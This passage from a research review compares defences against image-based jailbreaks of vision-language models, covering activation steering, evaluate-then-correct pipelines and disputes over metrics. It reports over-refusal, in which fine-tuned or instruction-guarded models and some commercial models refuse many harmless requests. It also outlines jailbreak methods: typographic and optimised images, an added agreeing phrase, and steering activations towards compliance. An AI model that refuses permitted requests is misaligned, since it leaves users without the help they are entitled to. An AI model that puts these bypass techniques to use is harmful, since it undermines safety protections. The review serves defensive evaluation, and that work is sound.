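JRS-Rem, from Wei and colleagues, also removes only part of the shift, but its direction $d$ runs from harmful requests that the model refused to harmful requests that it answered. If $\Delta h$ is the shift caused by the image, the part along $d$ has size $s = \Delta h \cdot d$, and the corrected activation is

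$$\hat{h} = h - s\,d \qquad \text{if } \frac{s}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert} > 0.2$$

In the two-number example, $s$ is 3 and the whole shift has length 5, so the ratio is 0.6 and JRS-Rem would make the correction. It does this at each layer where the ratio exceeds the threshold, just before the model writes its first token.

Wei and colleagues ran all three methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, along with ECSO. The attacks below combined harmful text with a generated picture and written words, and the ScienceQA questions are harmless:

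| Defence | Attack success, HADES | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | ScienceQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 64.0% |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 64.1% |
| ECSO, without its self-judgement | 31.6% | 23.1% | 57.8% |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 11.7% | 64.0% |

CMRM did far worse here than in its own paper. The 3.15% was a best case on different data. Wei and colleagues also used the version that calculates a separate shift for each request. It did much better on another model, ShareGPT4V-7B, cutting attack success on the same MM-SafetyBench inputs from 73.1% to 12.3%.

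The comparison is also unfair to ECSO. Wei and colleagues removed its self-judgement, so every question went through the caption step, including harmless ones. They kept JRS-Rem's threshold, which stops it from acting on most harmless questions. In Gou and colleagues' experiments, ECSO with self-judgement had almost no effect on general tests, so its 6.2-point loss on ScienceQA probably overstates how much it lowers scores in normal use.

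JRS-Rem was less effective when the harm was missing from the typed text. On HADES questions rewritten to refer to the harmful activity only indirectly, it reduced attack success from 67.0% to 35.3%. This makes sense because a model has less reason to refuse the rewritten text even without the image, so undoing the image's effect can't fully restore a refusal.

### Does the model know that the request is harmful?

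Wei and colleagues designed JRS-Rem around their claim that models recognise harmful requests but fail to refuse them. To test whether their direction controls refusal, they also pushed activations the other way, towards compliance. LLaVA-1.5-7B then answered between 67.7% and 80.1% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, depending on the strength of the push. A push of equal size in a random direction made it answer at most 1.6% of them.

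This is good evidence that the direction affects refusal, but weaker evidence that the model recognises harm. Wei and colleagues found the direction by comparing refused requests with answered ones, and a direction that made the model refuse everything would pass the same test.

The scores on harmless questions give a little evidence that JRS-Rem doesn't cause refusals at random, since random refusals would lower them. But these questions produced almost no shift along the direction, so JRS-Rem rarely changed anything. Harmless questions about violent pictures would be a better test. If JRS-Rem made a large correction and the model still answered them, the model would probably have some other way of distinguishing them from harmful requests.

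### Removing several directions at once

Harmful requests may differ from harmless ones in more than one direction. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes several directions. Its method, CARE, first blocks different layers to find which ones most affect attack success. These were layers 16–18 in LLaVA-OneVision and 12–14 in Qwen2.5-VL.

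CARE then looks for directions along which activations vary much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. If $C_m$ and $C_b$ are the covariance matrices for harmful and harmless inputs, which describe how activations vary in each group, the directions $u$ solve

$$C_m u = \lambda C_b u$$

The directions with the largest $\lambda$ form the harmful subspace. CARE removes the part of each activation that lies in this subspace and adds back some of what a typical harmless input would have there. It finds separate subspaces for image tokens and text tokens, then combines the two corrections.

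On MM-SafetyBench, the method reduced the attack success rate from 36.3% to 8.7% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 36.5% to 9.1% on LLaVA-OneVision. Random subspaces had almost no effect. The image part of the method mattered most against optimised images. Without it, one attack using such images succeeded 46.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 4.6% with the full method.

Fu and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-VL's score on MM-Vet fell by 5.73%, so the removed directions probably contained some useful information. Their search for the right layers may matter less than they suggest, since corrections in Qwen2.5-VL's middle layers left an average attack success rate of 11.5%, only slightly lower than the 12.1% for early layers.

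The paper gives LLaVA-OneVision's attack success rate on JailBreakV without protection as 45.71% in one table and 22.03% in another, and CARE's apparent benefit depends heavily on which figure is used. The formula for removing the subspace works only if the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which the method as printed doesn't ensure.

### An audit of five candidates

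Most of these methods come with favourable results from their own developers. In July 2026, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, compared five candidates under the same conditions:

- **Image shift:** subtract the average change caused by adding a harmless image.
- **Text refusal direction:** subtract a direction found by comparing text requests that the model refused with those it answered.
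- **Attack direction:** subtract the difference between the shifts caused by attack images and harmless images.
- **Instruction:** tell the model to ignore the image, without touching its activations.
- **Random direction:** subtract a random change of the same size, as a control.

They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B, changing activations at an early, middle and late layer of each, for 15 combinations in total. The attacks came from FigStep, HADES, JailBreakV and MM-SafetyBench, and the researchers kept only requests that the model refused without an image. For each request, every change had the same size, so differences in the results should come from the direction alone.

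Yin and colleagues call the text refusal direction "CMRM-like" and the attack direction "ShiftDC-like", but neither label matches Wei and colleagues' description of the method it refers to. CMRM subtracts a shift caused by an image, which is closer to the audit's image shift than to its text refusal direction. ShiftDC finds its direction from text requests. The audit is therefore better evidence about types of direction than about CMRM and ShiftDC.

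In the main result, subtracting the image shift at the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised refusals of 63 held-out requests with an image from 10 (15.9%) to 39 (61.9%). The random change left the rate at 15.9%, so simply disturbing the network doesn't restore refusals. Subtracting the image shift beat the random change by a statistically significant margin in 13 of the 15 combinations, or 11 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

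The size of the improvement is much less certain. When Yin and colleagues compared all five candidates, applying the image shift at the same layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised refusals only to 34.9%. They explain that this run mixed the requests used to calculate the direction with the held-out ones, but that would normally make a defence look better. A separate test of 40 requests gave 32.5%, so the 61.9% may be unusually high.

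No candidate was best for every model family. Yin and colleagues looked for the best combinations of more refusals and little loss of accuracy on MMBench:

| Model family | Leading candidates |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Image shift and attack direction, tied |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Instruction to ignore the image |
| Qwen2-VL | Attack direction |
| Pixtral | Image shift |

Averaged over all 15 combinations, the instruction raised refusals by 26.7 percentage points, the attack direction by 25.9 and the image shift by 21.9. This weakens the case for methods that change activations, because an instruction needs no access to the network. However, the instruction's effect depends heavily on its wording. In one set of Pixtral tests, a mild instruction raised refusals only from 18.8% to 20.8%, while an emphatic one raised them to 81.2%.

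The accuracy results need checking because the image shift and the text refusal direction have identical accuracy, to three decimal places, in all 15 combinations on both versions of MMBench. Two different changes would be unlikely to match 30 times, so the software may have applied the same change twice. Yin and colleagues rely on these figures when they recommend the image shift partly because it preserves accuracy.

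Yin and colleagues also found that the image shift and the text refusal direction partly overlap. The cosine similarity between them was positive in all 15 combinations of model and layer and averaged 0.35, while random directions would average close to zero. This fits the idea that images push a model towards compliance. But Yin and colleagues put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 33,000 by treating the 15 results as independent. Layers of the same model are related, and if each of the five models is counted once, the odds would be 1 in 32.

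A direction from one model can't simply be used in another. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both have activations with 5,120 numbers, but their image shifts were almost at right angles, and swapping them restored no refusals. This is expected, because nothing in separate training makes two networks use the same number for the same purpose. Directions are more reusable within one model. Wei and colleagues calculated JRS-Rem's direction from three different datasets, and the choice of dataset changed its attack success rates by at most 1.7 points.

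### What counts as a refusal?

The audit's main results come from searching for refusal phrases at the start of the answer. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the answers instead, the mean gain from the image shift fell from 41 to 8 percentage points, which suggests a far smaller practical benefit. The image shift still beat the random change in 13 of the 15 combinations, so its effect seems real under either measure.

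The gain shrank mainly because the judge counted 81% to 95% of the unprotected answers as refusals, compared with 11% to 32% for the phrase search. Phrase matching can miss real refusals, as Guo and colleagues found with Qwen2.5, but the judge may have counted too many answers as refusals. Wei and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three methods agreed, and by that measure LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to most similar attacks. People would need to read a sample of the audit's answers to find out which measure is more accurate.

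### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Extra model | Preparation | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | Token probabilities and control over each token | Reward model | None beyond a trained reward model | Scores ten candidates for every token |
| Image shift | Activations | None | 50–97 requests paired with harmless images | Up to one pass over the request without its image |
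| JRS-Rem | Activations | None | 50 refused and 50 answered harmful requests | Two extra passes over the input |
| CARE | Activations | None | Harmful and harmless examples | A correction in selected layers |
| ETA | Control over the opening words and each sentence | CLIP and a reward model | Two thresholds | Two checks, then five candidates per sentence if both flag |

Changing activations usually takes less computation than running a reward model, and calculating the image shift takes only minutes on one graphics processor. But changing activations requires access to the inside of the network, which companies rarely give to outside developers. Customers who can only send requests to a model would have to rely on prompts, captions or checks on the answer.

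Steering can also be combined with an evaluator. JRS-Rem already includes a simple one, a threshold on the activations that determines whether to intervene. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0 on LLaVA-1.5-7B cut attack success on HADES only from 12.4% to 11.4%, while ScienceQA accuracy fell from 64.0% to 59.3%. Intervening selectively therefore preserved accuracy with only a small loss of safety. Yin and colleagues likewise found that subtracting the image shift only when it was unusually large kept almost all of the extra refusals.

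Like GuardAlign, these methods don't check the finished answer. A pipeline could use ETA's reward model to judge each draft, steer generation only when a draft fails, and then check the steered answer. To test whether this works better than ETA's own correction, researchers could run both on the same flagged drafts and compare how many safe, useful answers each produces.

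## How far do these pipelines cut unsafe answers to image-based attacks?

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ECSO, ETA and GuardAlign all make unsafe answers less common, and each has a lower unsafe rate than its predecessor on every standard test. The table gives the share of answers that MD-Judge labelled unsafe:

| Test | No defence | ECSO | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL Harm | 46.04% | 23.40% | 16.98% | 10.31% |
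| MM-SafetyBench | 40.46% | 15.89% | 15.83% | 9.65% |
| FigStep | 58.60% | 37.40% | 7.80% | 3.40% |
| FigStep with added phrase | 62.00% | 59.00% | 22.60% | 15.30% |
| Optimised image with added phrase | 97.50% | 95.00% | 22.50% | 15.00% |

The figures for GuardAlign come from Zhu and colleagues, and the others come from Ding and colleagues. The added phrase pushes the model to start its answer by agreeing. The MM-SafetyBench row covers only pictures that combine a generated scene with written words, so each of its figures comes from 1,680 answers.

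The differences between the pipelines depend heavily on the test. On MM-SafetyBench, ECSO left 267 unsafe answers and ETA left 266. On the 500 plain FigStep requests, ECSO left 187 and ETA left 39. With the added phrase, ECSO prevented 15 of the 310 unsafe answers and ETA prevented 197.

Even a low unsafe rate leaves a service exposed to someone who keeps trying. If each FigStep request had an independent 3.4% chance of an unsafe answer, 20 requests would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one. At ETA's 7.8%, the chance would be about 80%. Real failures probably cluster around certain subjects, so a user who found one of those subjects could succeed more often.

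### Results on other models

ETA usually beats ECSO on other models too. Across four models and five tests, Ding and colleagues found a lower unsafe rate with ETA in 18 of 20 comparisons and a tie in one. The exception was LLaVA-1.5-13B on plain FigStep requests, where ECSO cut the rate from 61.6% to 15.0% and ETA only to 22.6%.

ETA's image score is unlikely to be the main reason ETA did worse on FigStep with the larger LLaVA model. The score depends only on the image, so it is the same for both models, and ETA did very well with the smaller one. The larger model may write harmful drafts that the reward model scores too highly, or ETA's correction may work less well on it. ECSO has the model judge its own drafts, so it could benefit from a larger model's better judgement.

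Oddly, with ETA in place, adding the phrase to FigStep lowered the unsafe rate on four of the seven models that Ding and colleagues tested. On InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B, for example, the rate fell from 17.4% to 10.8%. Perhaps the phrase makes harmful drafts more explicit, which makes them easier for the reward model to flag.

Llama-3.2-11B-Vision is a harder case for showing improvement, because its developers had already trained it to refuse harmful requests with images:

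| Test | No defence | ECSO | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL Harm | 7.17% | 6.58% | 2.64% | 1.25% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 19.17% | 16.78% | 3.99% | 2.28% |
| FigStep | 41.60% | 35.20% | 8.20% | 3.50% |
| FigStep with added phrase | 44.00% | 33.50% | 3.20% | 3.00% |
| Optimised image with added phrase | 15.00% | 13.50% | 7.50% | 3.50% |

The unprotected model gave unsafe answers to 208 of the 500 FigStep requests, so safety training had clearly not solved the problem of text in images. ETA reduced the number of unsafe answers to 41. On SPA-VL Harm, it reduced them from 19 to 7 out of 265, a smaller drop in absolute terms. The ECSO figures come from Zhu and colleagues, who found that ECSO helped this model much less than ETA did.

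Fine-tuning can produce similar results on SPA-VL Harm. Zhu and colleagues report an unsafe rate of 12.96% for LLaVA-1.5-7B with extra safety training and no pipeline, compared with 16.98% for ETA and 10.31% for GuardAlign. Adding GuardAlign to the fine-tuned model lowered the rate to 9.37%, so the two approaches can be combined for a small extra gain.

### ETA's 87.5% reduction

The abstract of the ETA paper reports an 87.5% reduction in the unsafe rate under attacks that use both image and text. This is the result for one model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose unsafe rate on the optimised-image test fell from 100% to 12.5%. The other six models improved less:

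| Model | Unsafe answers without defence, out of 40 | With ETA | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 5 | 87.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39 | 9 | 77% |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 39 | 10 | 74% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 25 | 7 | 72% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 28 | 8 | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 3 | 2 | 33% |

The last two percentages mean very little because they reflect changes of three answers and one answer, respectively. ETA still had a large effect on the five models that were easy to attack, preventing between 71% and 87.5% of their unsafe answers.

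These counts assume one answer to each of 40 instructions. Ding and colleagues don't state the number in their description of the test, but Qi and colleagues' original test has 40. All 30 published rates for this test, 18 from the judging model and 12 from refusal phrases, are multiples of 2.5%, which is one answer in 40. A test with 80 answers would almost certainly have produced some rates in between, such as 21.25%.

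With so few instructions, chance has a large influence. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a percentage from a small sample:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of answers, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For ETA on LLaVA-1.5-7B, $p = 9/40$ gives a range of about 12% to 38%. For ECSO, 38 unsafe answers out of 40 give 83% to 99%, so ETA's advantage over ECSO is much too large to be due to chance. GuardAlign's 15% would be 6 of 40, with a range of 7% to 29%. That range overlaps so much with ETA's that the test isn't enough to tell which of the two is safer.

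The calculation also leaves out uncertainty about how results vary between pictures, because all 40 instructions came with the same optimised picture. The interval describes how results might vary with other instructions, but a defence that happened to detect this picture could miss another.

Much of the attack's success probably comes from the added phrase. On the text-only AdvBench, the phrase raised the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 1.92% to 96.92% and that of InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B from 11.15% to 97.12%, so adding a picture could hardly make these models less safe. InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B had a lower unsafe rate on the test with the picture (7.5%) than on AdvBench with the phrase (37.31%), although the instructions differed. Running the 40 instructions with the picture but without the phrase would better measure protection against optimised images.

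### Can chance explain GuardAlign's lead?

GuardAlign has the lowest unsafe rate for all seven models on all five tests, but the size of its lead varies widely. For Llama on FigStep with the added phrase, its rate is 3.0% and ETA's is 3.2%, a difference of one answer in 500. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench, its lead over ETA is 6.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 8 points if the two sets of answers are independent.

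SPA-VL Harm has only 265 questions, so its results are less certain. By the same calculation, GuardAlign's lead over ETA is between 1 and 12 points, and ETA's lead over ECSO is between roughly zero and 13. Because all the pipelines answered the same questions, researchers could compare two of them more precisely by counting the questions on which only one of the two failed, but they would need the verdict on each answer.

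A more basic problem is that many of GuardAlign's figures don't correspond to a whole number of answers. On the optimised-image test, Zhu and colleagues report that 6.5% of LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers and 3.5% of Llama's were unsafe, which would be 2.6 and 1.4 answers out of 40. A single run over 40 instructions can't produce either result.

Averaging several runs could explain these fractions. Five runs would give 200 answers, and all seven of GuardAlign's rates on this test match whole numbers of answers out of 200. But five runs can't explain its results on SPA-VL Harm, which has 265 questions. The 10.31% for LLaVA-1.5-7B would be 27.3 answers in one run, or 136.6 of the 1,325 answers in five. None of GuardAlign's seven rates on SPA-VL Harm matches a whole number of answers out of 265, whereas all 18 of Ding and colleagues' rates do.

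Zhu and colleagues don't report how many runs they did or how many instructions the optimised-image test contained. They may have averaged the results in some other way, left out some questions or used different numbers of runs for different tests. The fractions make it impossible to calculate GuardAlign's uncertainty properly, so its intervals above are only rough guides. The fractions don't show that its improvements are wrong. Publishing the answers and verdicts would resolve the question.

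The comparison with ETA also combines separate experiments. Zhu and colleagues seem to have copied their figures for ETA and for no defence from Ding and colleagues. The figures match to the last digit for all seven models on all five tests, and ETA samples its candidate sentences at random, so a new run would almost certainly have changed some of its 35 results. Only the results for GuardAlign are new, along with those for ECSO on three models for which Ding and colleagues had reported no defence other than ETA. Differences in software or generation settings could account for part of the gap between ETA and GuardAlign.

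### The judging model and the phrase search disagree

The choice of metric can matter more than the choice of pipeline. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B from MD-Judge, which reads the whole answer, and from a search for refusal phrases:

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench, judging model | MM-SafetyBench, phrases | FigStep, judging model | FigStep, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.46% | 84.46% | 58.60% | 86.40% |
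| ECSO | 15.89% | 72.44% | 37.40% | 79.29% |
| ETA | 15.83% | 53.39% | 7.80% | 32.40% |
| GuardAlign | 9.65% | 45.52% | 3.40% | 25.40% |

With ETA on MM-SafetyBench, 897 of the 1,680 answers contained none of the listed refusal phrases, but MD-Judge labelled only 266 answers unsafe. The phrase search therefore counted as successful attacks at least 631 answers that MD-Judge labelled safe. Some of these may be harmless descriptions of the picture or sensible advice, and others may be harmful answers that MD-Judge missed.

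The comparison between ETA and ECSO also depends on the metric. On MM-SafetyBench, the judging model rates them equally safe, while the phrase search puts ETA 19 points ahead. At least part of that lead is artificial, because ETA's prefix is on the phrase list.

For LLaVA-1.5-13B on FigStep, the two metrics rank ECSO and ETA in opposite order. MD-Judge classified 15.0% of ECSO's answers as unsafe, compared with 22.6% of ETA's, but the phrase search gave ECSO the higher attack success rate, at 53.8% compared with 28.8%.

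Ding and colleagues use the judging model, MD-Judge, as their main measure because phrase matching can label safe answers unsafe and unsafe answers safe. This choice seems right, but MD-Judge, like ETA's reward model, takes only text as input. If both miss the same kind of harmful answer, ETA will leave it unchanged and the test will count it as safe. Human ratings of a sample of answers would show how often this happens.

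### How often would they agree by chance?

Guo and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare phrase matching with Llama-Guard:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two methods agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each method flags 80% of answers at random, they will agree on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of them. An observed agreement of 68% would give a kappa of zero, and perfect agreement would give 1. Guo and colleagues found kappa values that were mostly negative or close to zero.

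A low kappa can be misleading when nearly all answers belong to one group. Suppose two methods each flag 95 of 100 answers, and both flag the same 90. They agree on 90% of the answers, but kappa is slightly negative because chance agreement would be 90.5%. Many of the unprotected models in Guo and colleagues' tests had very high attack success rates, so this effect may have lowered some of their kappa values.

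But it can't explain the disagreement in Ding and colleagues' MM-SafetyBench results. For unprotected LLaVA-1.5-7B, the phrase search flagged 84.46% of answers and MD-Judge flagged 40.46%. Even if MD-Judge flagged only answers that the phrase search also flagged, the two would disagree on 44% of answers. They could agree on at most 56%, compared with 43.4% expected by chance, so kappa could be at most 0.22. This supports Guo and colleagues' finding, using a different judging model.

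Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. Guo and colleagues point out that MM-SafetyBench includes cases outside the categories that Llama-Guard uses. A judging model may classify an answer as safe because its rules allow it, while the benchmark requires a refusal. Better phrase matching wouldn't resolve such cases, because researchers first have to agree on what the model should refuse.

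### Answering and then saying "I'm sorry"

To show how easily the phrase search can go wrong, Guo and colleagues told three models to answer every question as usual and then add "I'm sorry". The attack success rate on FigStep fell to nearly zero for all three, although the added words made the answers no safer.

They also tried the instruction on MM-Vet, where all the questions are harmless. It raised the models' measured refusal rate from zero to nearly 100%, but accuracy fell only modestly because the responses still contained the answers. InternVL2, the best of the three at following instructions, reached a refusal rate of 100% with only a slight loss of accuracy.

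"Answer, then apologise" is a useful control for any test based on refusal phrases. If a proposed defence scores no better than this control, its score is no evidence that it prevents harm. Researchers could also remove any phrases the pipeline itself adds, then search what remains of each answer. For ETA, that would mean deleting the opening "As an AI assistant," and checking whether the rest still contains a refusal.

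### Do other research groups get the same results?

ECSO's results are easier to check than ETA's or GuardAlign's, because other groups have run it themselves. Gou and colleagues first tested it on eight of MM-SafetyBench's 13 scenarios, with GPT-4 as the judge and people checking the verdicts. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and pictures with both a scene and written words, the average share of harmful answers fell from 51.2% to 13.6%. (The starting figure comes from the eight separate results, since the average that the paper prints doesn't match them.)

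ECSO's improvement varied a lot between scenarios. The share of harmless answers rose from 25.8% to 92.8% for illegal activity, but only from 69.7% to 76.2% for pornography. Gou and colleagues left five of the benchmark's 13 scenarios out of this comparison because even text-only language models do badly on them. An average over the remaining eight therefore makes ECSO look better than an average over all 13 would.

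Ding and colleagues and Wei and colleagues later tested ECSO on MM-SafetyBench with the same model:

| Who ran the test | Without defence | With ECSO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gou and colleagues, eight scenarios | 51.2% | 13.6% | 73% |
| Ding and colleagues, all 13 scenarios | 40.46% | 15.89% | 61% |
| Wei and colleagues, without ECSO's self-judgement | 81.4% | 23.1% | 72% |

The starting rates differ widely because the groups used different questions and judges, and because Wei and colleagues also put harmful content in the typed text. But ECSO prevented 61% to 73% of the harmful answers in each of the three tests, which is reasonably good evidence that it works on this kind of attack, at least for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

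Results for unprotected models can vary just as much, even when the test and metric are nominally the same. Guo and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 53.2% on FigStep for LLaVA-1.5-13B without a defence. Their paper also reproduces two other figures for the same undefended model, 92.9% from Zong and colleagues and 70.47% from the developers of AdaShield, a defence that adds protective instructions to the prompt. Ding and colleagues report 90.2% for the model, also without a defence.

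The groups may have used different subsets of FigStep, prompts, generation settings or lists of phrases. The gap of almost 40 points is larger than the difference between many defences, so a 50% attack success rate could be a large improvement in one group's experiment and almost none in another's. Researchers testing a new defence therefore need to measure the attack success rate without it, and if they compare it with ETA or ECSO, they should run all of them with the same questions, settings and judge.

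## What do they cost in helpfulness, false refusals and time?

Most people who use a vision-language model never try to jailbreak it. A defence that checks and corrects the model's answers does little for them, and it may make those answers worse, refuse harmless requests or keep them waiting. A defence can avoid one of these problems and still have another. For example, a model that refuses every request is very fast, but it also refuses the harmless ones.

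### Scores on ordinary questions

Ding and colleagues measured helpfulness partly with general tests of visual ability. These are some of their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, along with Zhu and colleagues' figures for GuardAlign. VQAv2 consists of open-ended questions about pictures, and the cognition part of MME tests reasoning.

| Defence | MME perception (out of 2,000) | MME cognition (out of 800) | ScienceQA | VQAv2 |
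|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,505.88 | 357.86 | 69.51 | 78.51 |
| ECSO | 1,495.88 | 360.00 | 69.36 | 78.39 |
| ETA | 1,506.13 | 357.86 | 69.51 | 78.51 |
| GuardAlign | 1,508.29 | 363.65 | 70.23 | 79.21 |
| Post-hoc fine-tuning on VLGuard | 1,420.66 | 332.50 | 67.33 | 76.87 |
| Mixed fine-tuning on VLGuard | 1,483.00 | 267.14 | 68.42 | 79.18 |

ETA hardly changes any score, and ECSO changes them only slightly. Fine-tuning has larger effects, some of them good. Mixed fine-tuning cut the cognition score by a quarter but raised the VQAv2 score. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, post-hoc fine-tuning raised the cognition score from 296 to 319. ECSO did worse on the 13B model than on the smaller one, lowering its MMBench score from 68.4 to 66.5, while ETA left it at 68.4.

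GuardAlign appears to improve the model on every test in the table. Zhu and colleagues suggest that masking removes misleading details from the image and that the attention change helps the model combine image and text. But they seem to have reused Ding and colleagues' scores for the unprotected model, as in the safety tests, so a difference in software or prompts could explain the 0.7-point gain on VQAv2.

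Ding and colleagues tested ETA with six models on two formats of MMMU-Pro, a harder test with questions from many academic subjects. In all 12 comparisons, the model's score was identical with and without ETA. Each format has 1,730 questions, so one more or one fewer correct answer would have changed the score by 0.06 points. The most likely explanation is that ETA almost never corrected anything.

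That is good evidence that false alarms are rare on academic questions, but it can't be used to judge the quality of corrected answers, because there were hardly any. One of the two formats, which puts the whole question inside an image, is weak evidence even about false alarms. The models got only 12% to 16% of these questions right, and a false alarm on an answer that was already wrong would usually leave the score unchanged.

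The stricter rules that Ding and colleagues tried on TextVQA give better evidence of how correction affects harmless answers. Using the image score alone wrongly flagged 4.44% of harmless cases and lowered accuracy by 2.68 points. The unprotected model answers 58.2% of the questions correctly, so if those false flags come from TextVQA itself, as seems likely, the correct answers among them account for about 2.6 points of accuracy. The correction step therefore seems to have made nearly all of those correct answers wrong.

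Some of this loss may come from the format of the corrected answers. A corrected answer begins with "As an AI assistant," so it could contain the right word and still be marked wrong, even though a person might find it useful.

### Is a corrected answer more helpful?

Ding and colleagues also compared answers directly on SPA-VL Help, a set of 265 questions from the same source as SPA-VL Harm. GPT-4-Turbo received two answers to each question and chose the more helpful one or declared a tie.

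| LLaVA-1.5-7B with ETA, compared with | ETA wins or ties | ETA loses |
|---|---|---|
| The unprotected model | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| ECSO | 80.8% | 19.2% |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| Post-hoc fine-tuning | 54.6% | 45.4% |

The 96.6% in the paper's abstract shows that ETA rarely makes an answer less helpful, but not how often it makes one better, because the figure counts ties as well as wins. Whenever ETA leaves a draft alone, the user gets the unprotected model's own answer, which should usually count as a tie. A pipeline that never corrected anything could therefore score close to 100%.

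Ties matter less in the comparisons with fine-tuned models, because those models write different answers throughout. Ding and colleagues report that ETA still won more often than it lost. Against post-hoc fine-tuning, it must therefore have won between 45.4% and 54.6% of comparisons, with at most 9.2% tied. Excluding ties, it won between 50% and 54.6%. With 265 questions, chance alone could move such a result by about six points in either direction, so the two were roughly equal in GPT-4-Turbo's ratings.

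The comparison with ECSO is more interesting, since ECSO also leaves most drafts unchanged. ETA lost to ECSO on 19.2% of the questions, or about 51, and Ding and colleagues say that ties were more common in this comparison. ETA's advantage may be real, but combining wins and ties into one figure of 80.8% makes it look larger than it is.

GPT-4-Turbo also gave GuardAlign's answers a score of 8.63 out of 10 on SPA-VL, 0.13 higher than ETA's. Harmlessness also raises that score, so the gap is little reason to prefer GuardAlign.

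### Harmless requests that a defence refuses

Ding and colleagues argue that ETA avoids over-refusal and illustrate this with one example, which can't show how often ETA would wrongly interfere. The picture shows someone using a car as a weapon, and the user asks how to prevent such crimes. ETA lets through LLaVA's draft, which gives sensible advice about policing and public awareness but also mistakenly recommends stricter gun laws as a way to limit crimes involving vehicles.

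Guo and colleagues tested refusals more systematically. They asked models to describe safe photographs and to answer questions from MM-SafetyBench that had been reworded to remove anything harmful. Models fine-tuned on VLGuard often refused both kinds of request, and so did models with AdaShield-S, a version of AdaShield that uses one fixed instruction.

The photographs are clearer evidence than the reworded questions, some of which made no sense without their original image. A model could reasonably decline to answer those, so Guo and colleagues looked at how much refusals increased with each defence.

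Both of these defences affect every request, whether or not it shows signs of harm. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and AdaShield-S adds its instruction to every prompt. Guo and colleagues did not include ECSO or ETA, which intervene only after flagging possible harm and so should refuse fewer harmless requests.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tit-for-Tat*, provide a direct comparison that includes ECSO. They also tested MLLM-Protector, an evaluate-then-correct pipeline in which one trained model detects harmful answers and another rewrites them. The table gives the share of harmless MM-SafetyBench requests that received an acceptable answer, according to a judging model:

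| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT4-v2-13B | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.0% | 97.1% |
| ECSO | 94.4% | 92.8% | 97.1% |
| MLLM-Protector | 94.5% | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| AdaShield | 66.1% | 53.7% | 36.7% |

The two pipelines lowered scores only slightly here, except that MLLM-Protector lowered MiniGPT4-v2's by eight points. AdaShield's losses fit what Guo and colleagues found with AdaShield-S. But AdaShield passed at least 95.7% of harmless VLGuard requests on two of the three models, so the result depends heavily on the choice of test.

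Correction can make answers worse without causing more false refusals. With ECSO, Qwen-VL-Chat accepted as many harmless requests as before, but its score on MM-Vet fell from 47.9 to 41.2, and its score for reading text in images fell from 36.4 to 25.2. Captions that leave out written details could explain these drops.

But the drop is suspiciously large. Gou and colleagues found that ECSO flagged at most 4.6% of answers on general tests, including those from Qwen-VL-Chat. A false alarm can lose only the mark for that question, so a drop of 6.7 points requires false alarms on at least 6.7% of the questions. Hao and colleagues also found that ECSO barely reduced the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 78.3% to 73.5%, whereas other groups had measured much larger reductions. Hao and colleagues may have run ECSO with different prompts or settings, and they were comparing it with their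 own defence.

### Tests designed to provoke false refusals

*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers sensitive subjects that general tests mostly avoid. It contains 300 harmless requests whose pictures might make a model refuse. One picture shows a dinosaur sculpture at an exhibition, and another is a poster against domestic violence. In a third, a girl holds a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage", and some models interpreted "it" as the girl.

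Refusal rates varied widely among the 20 models. Human reviewers found that Claude 3 Opus refused 76.3% of the harmless requests on its website but only 30.7% through its API. Instructions or filters added by the website might explain the gap, but Li and colleagues did not isolate the cause. GPT-4o refused 8% through its API. Li and colleagues also made harmful versions of the requests, and models that refused more of those tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

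Their definition of refusal includes answers that offer general guidance without addressing the question. It would therefore count many answers from a pipeline like ETA as refusals, because ETA often handles flagged requests this way. Some refusals may also be defensible. For 9% of the requests, most of the five reviewers thought that an AI system could not answer without providing harmful content.

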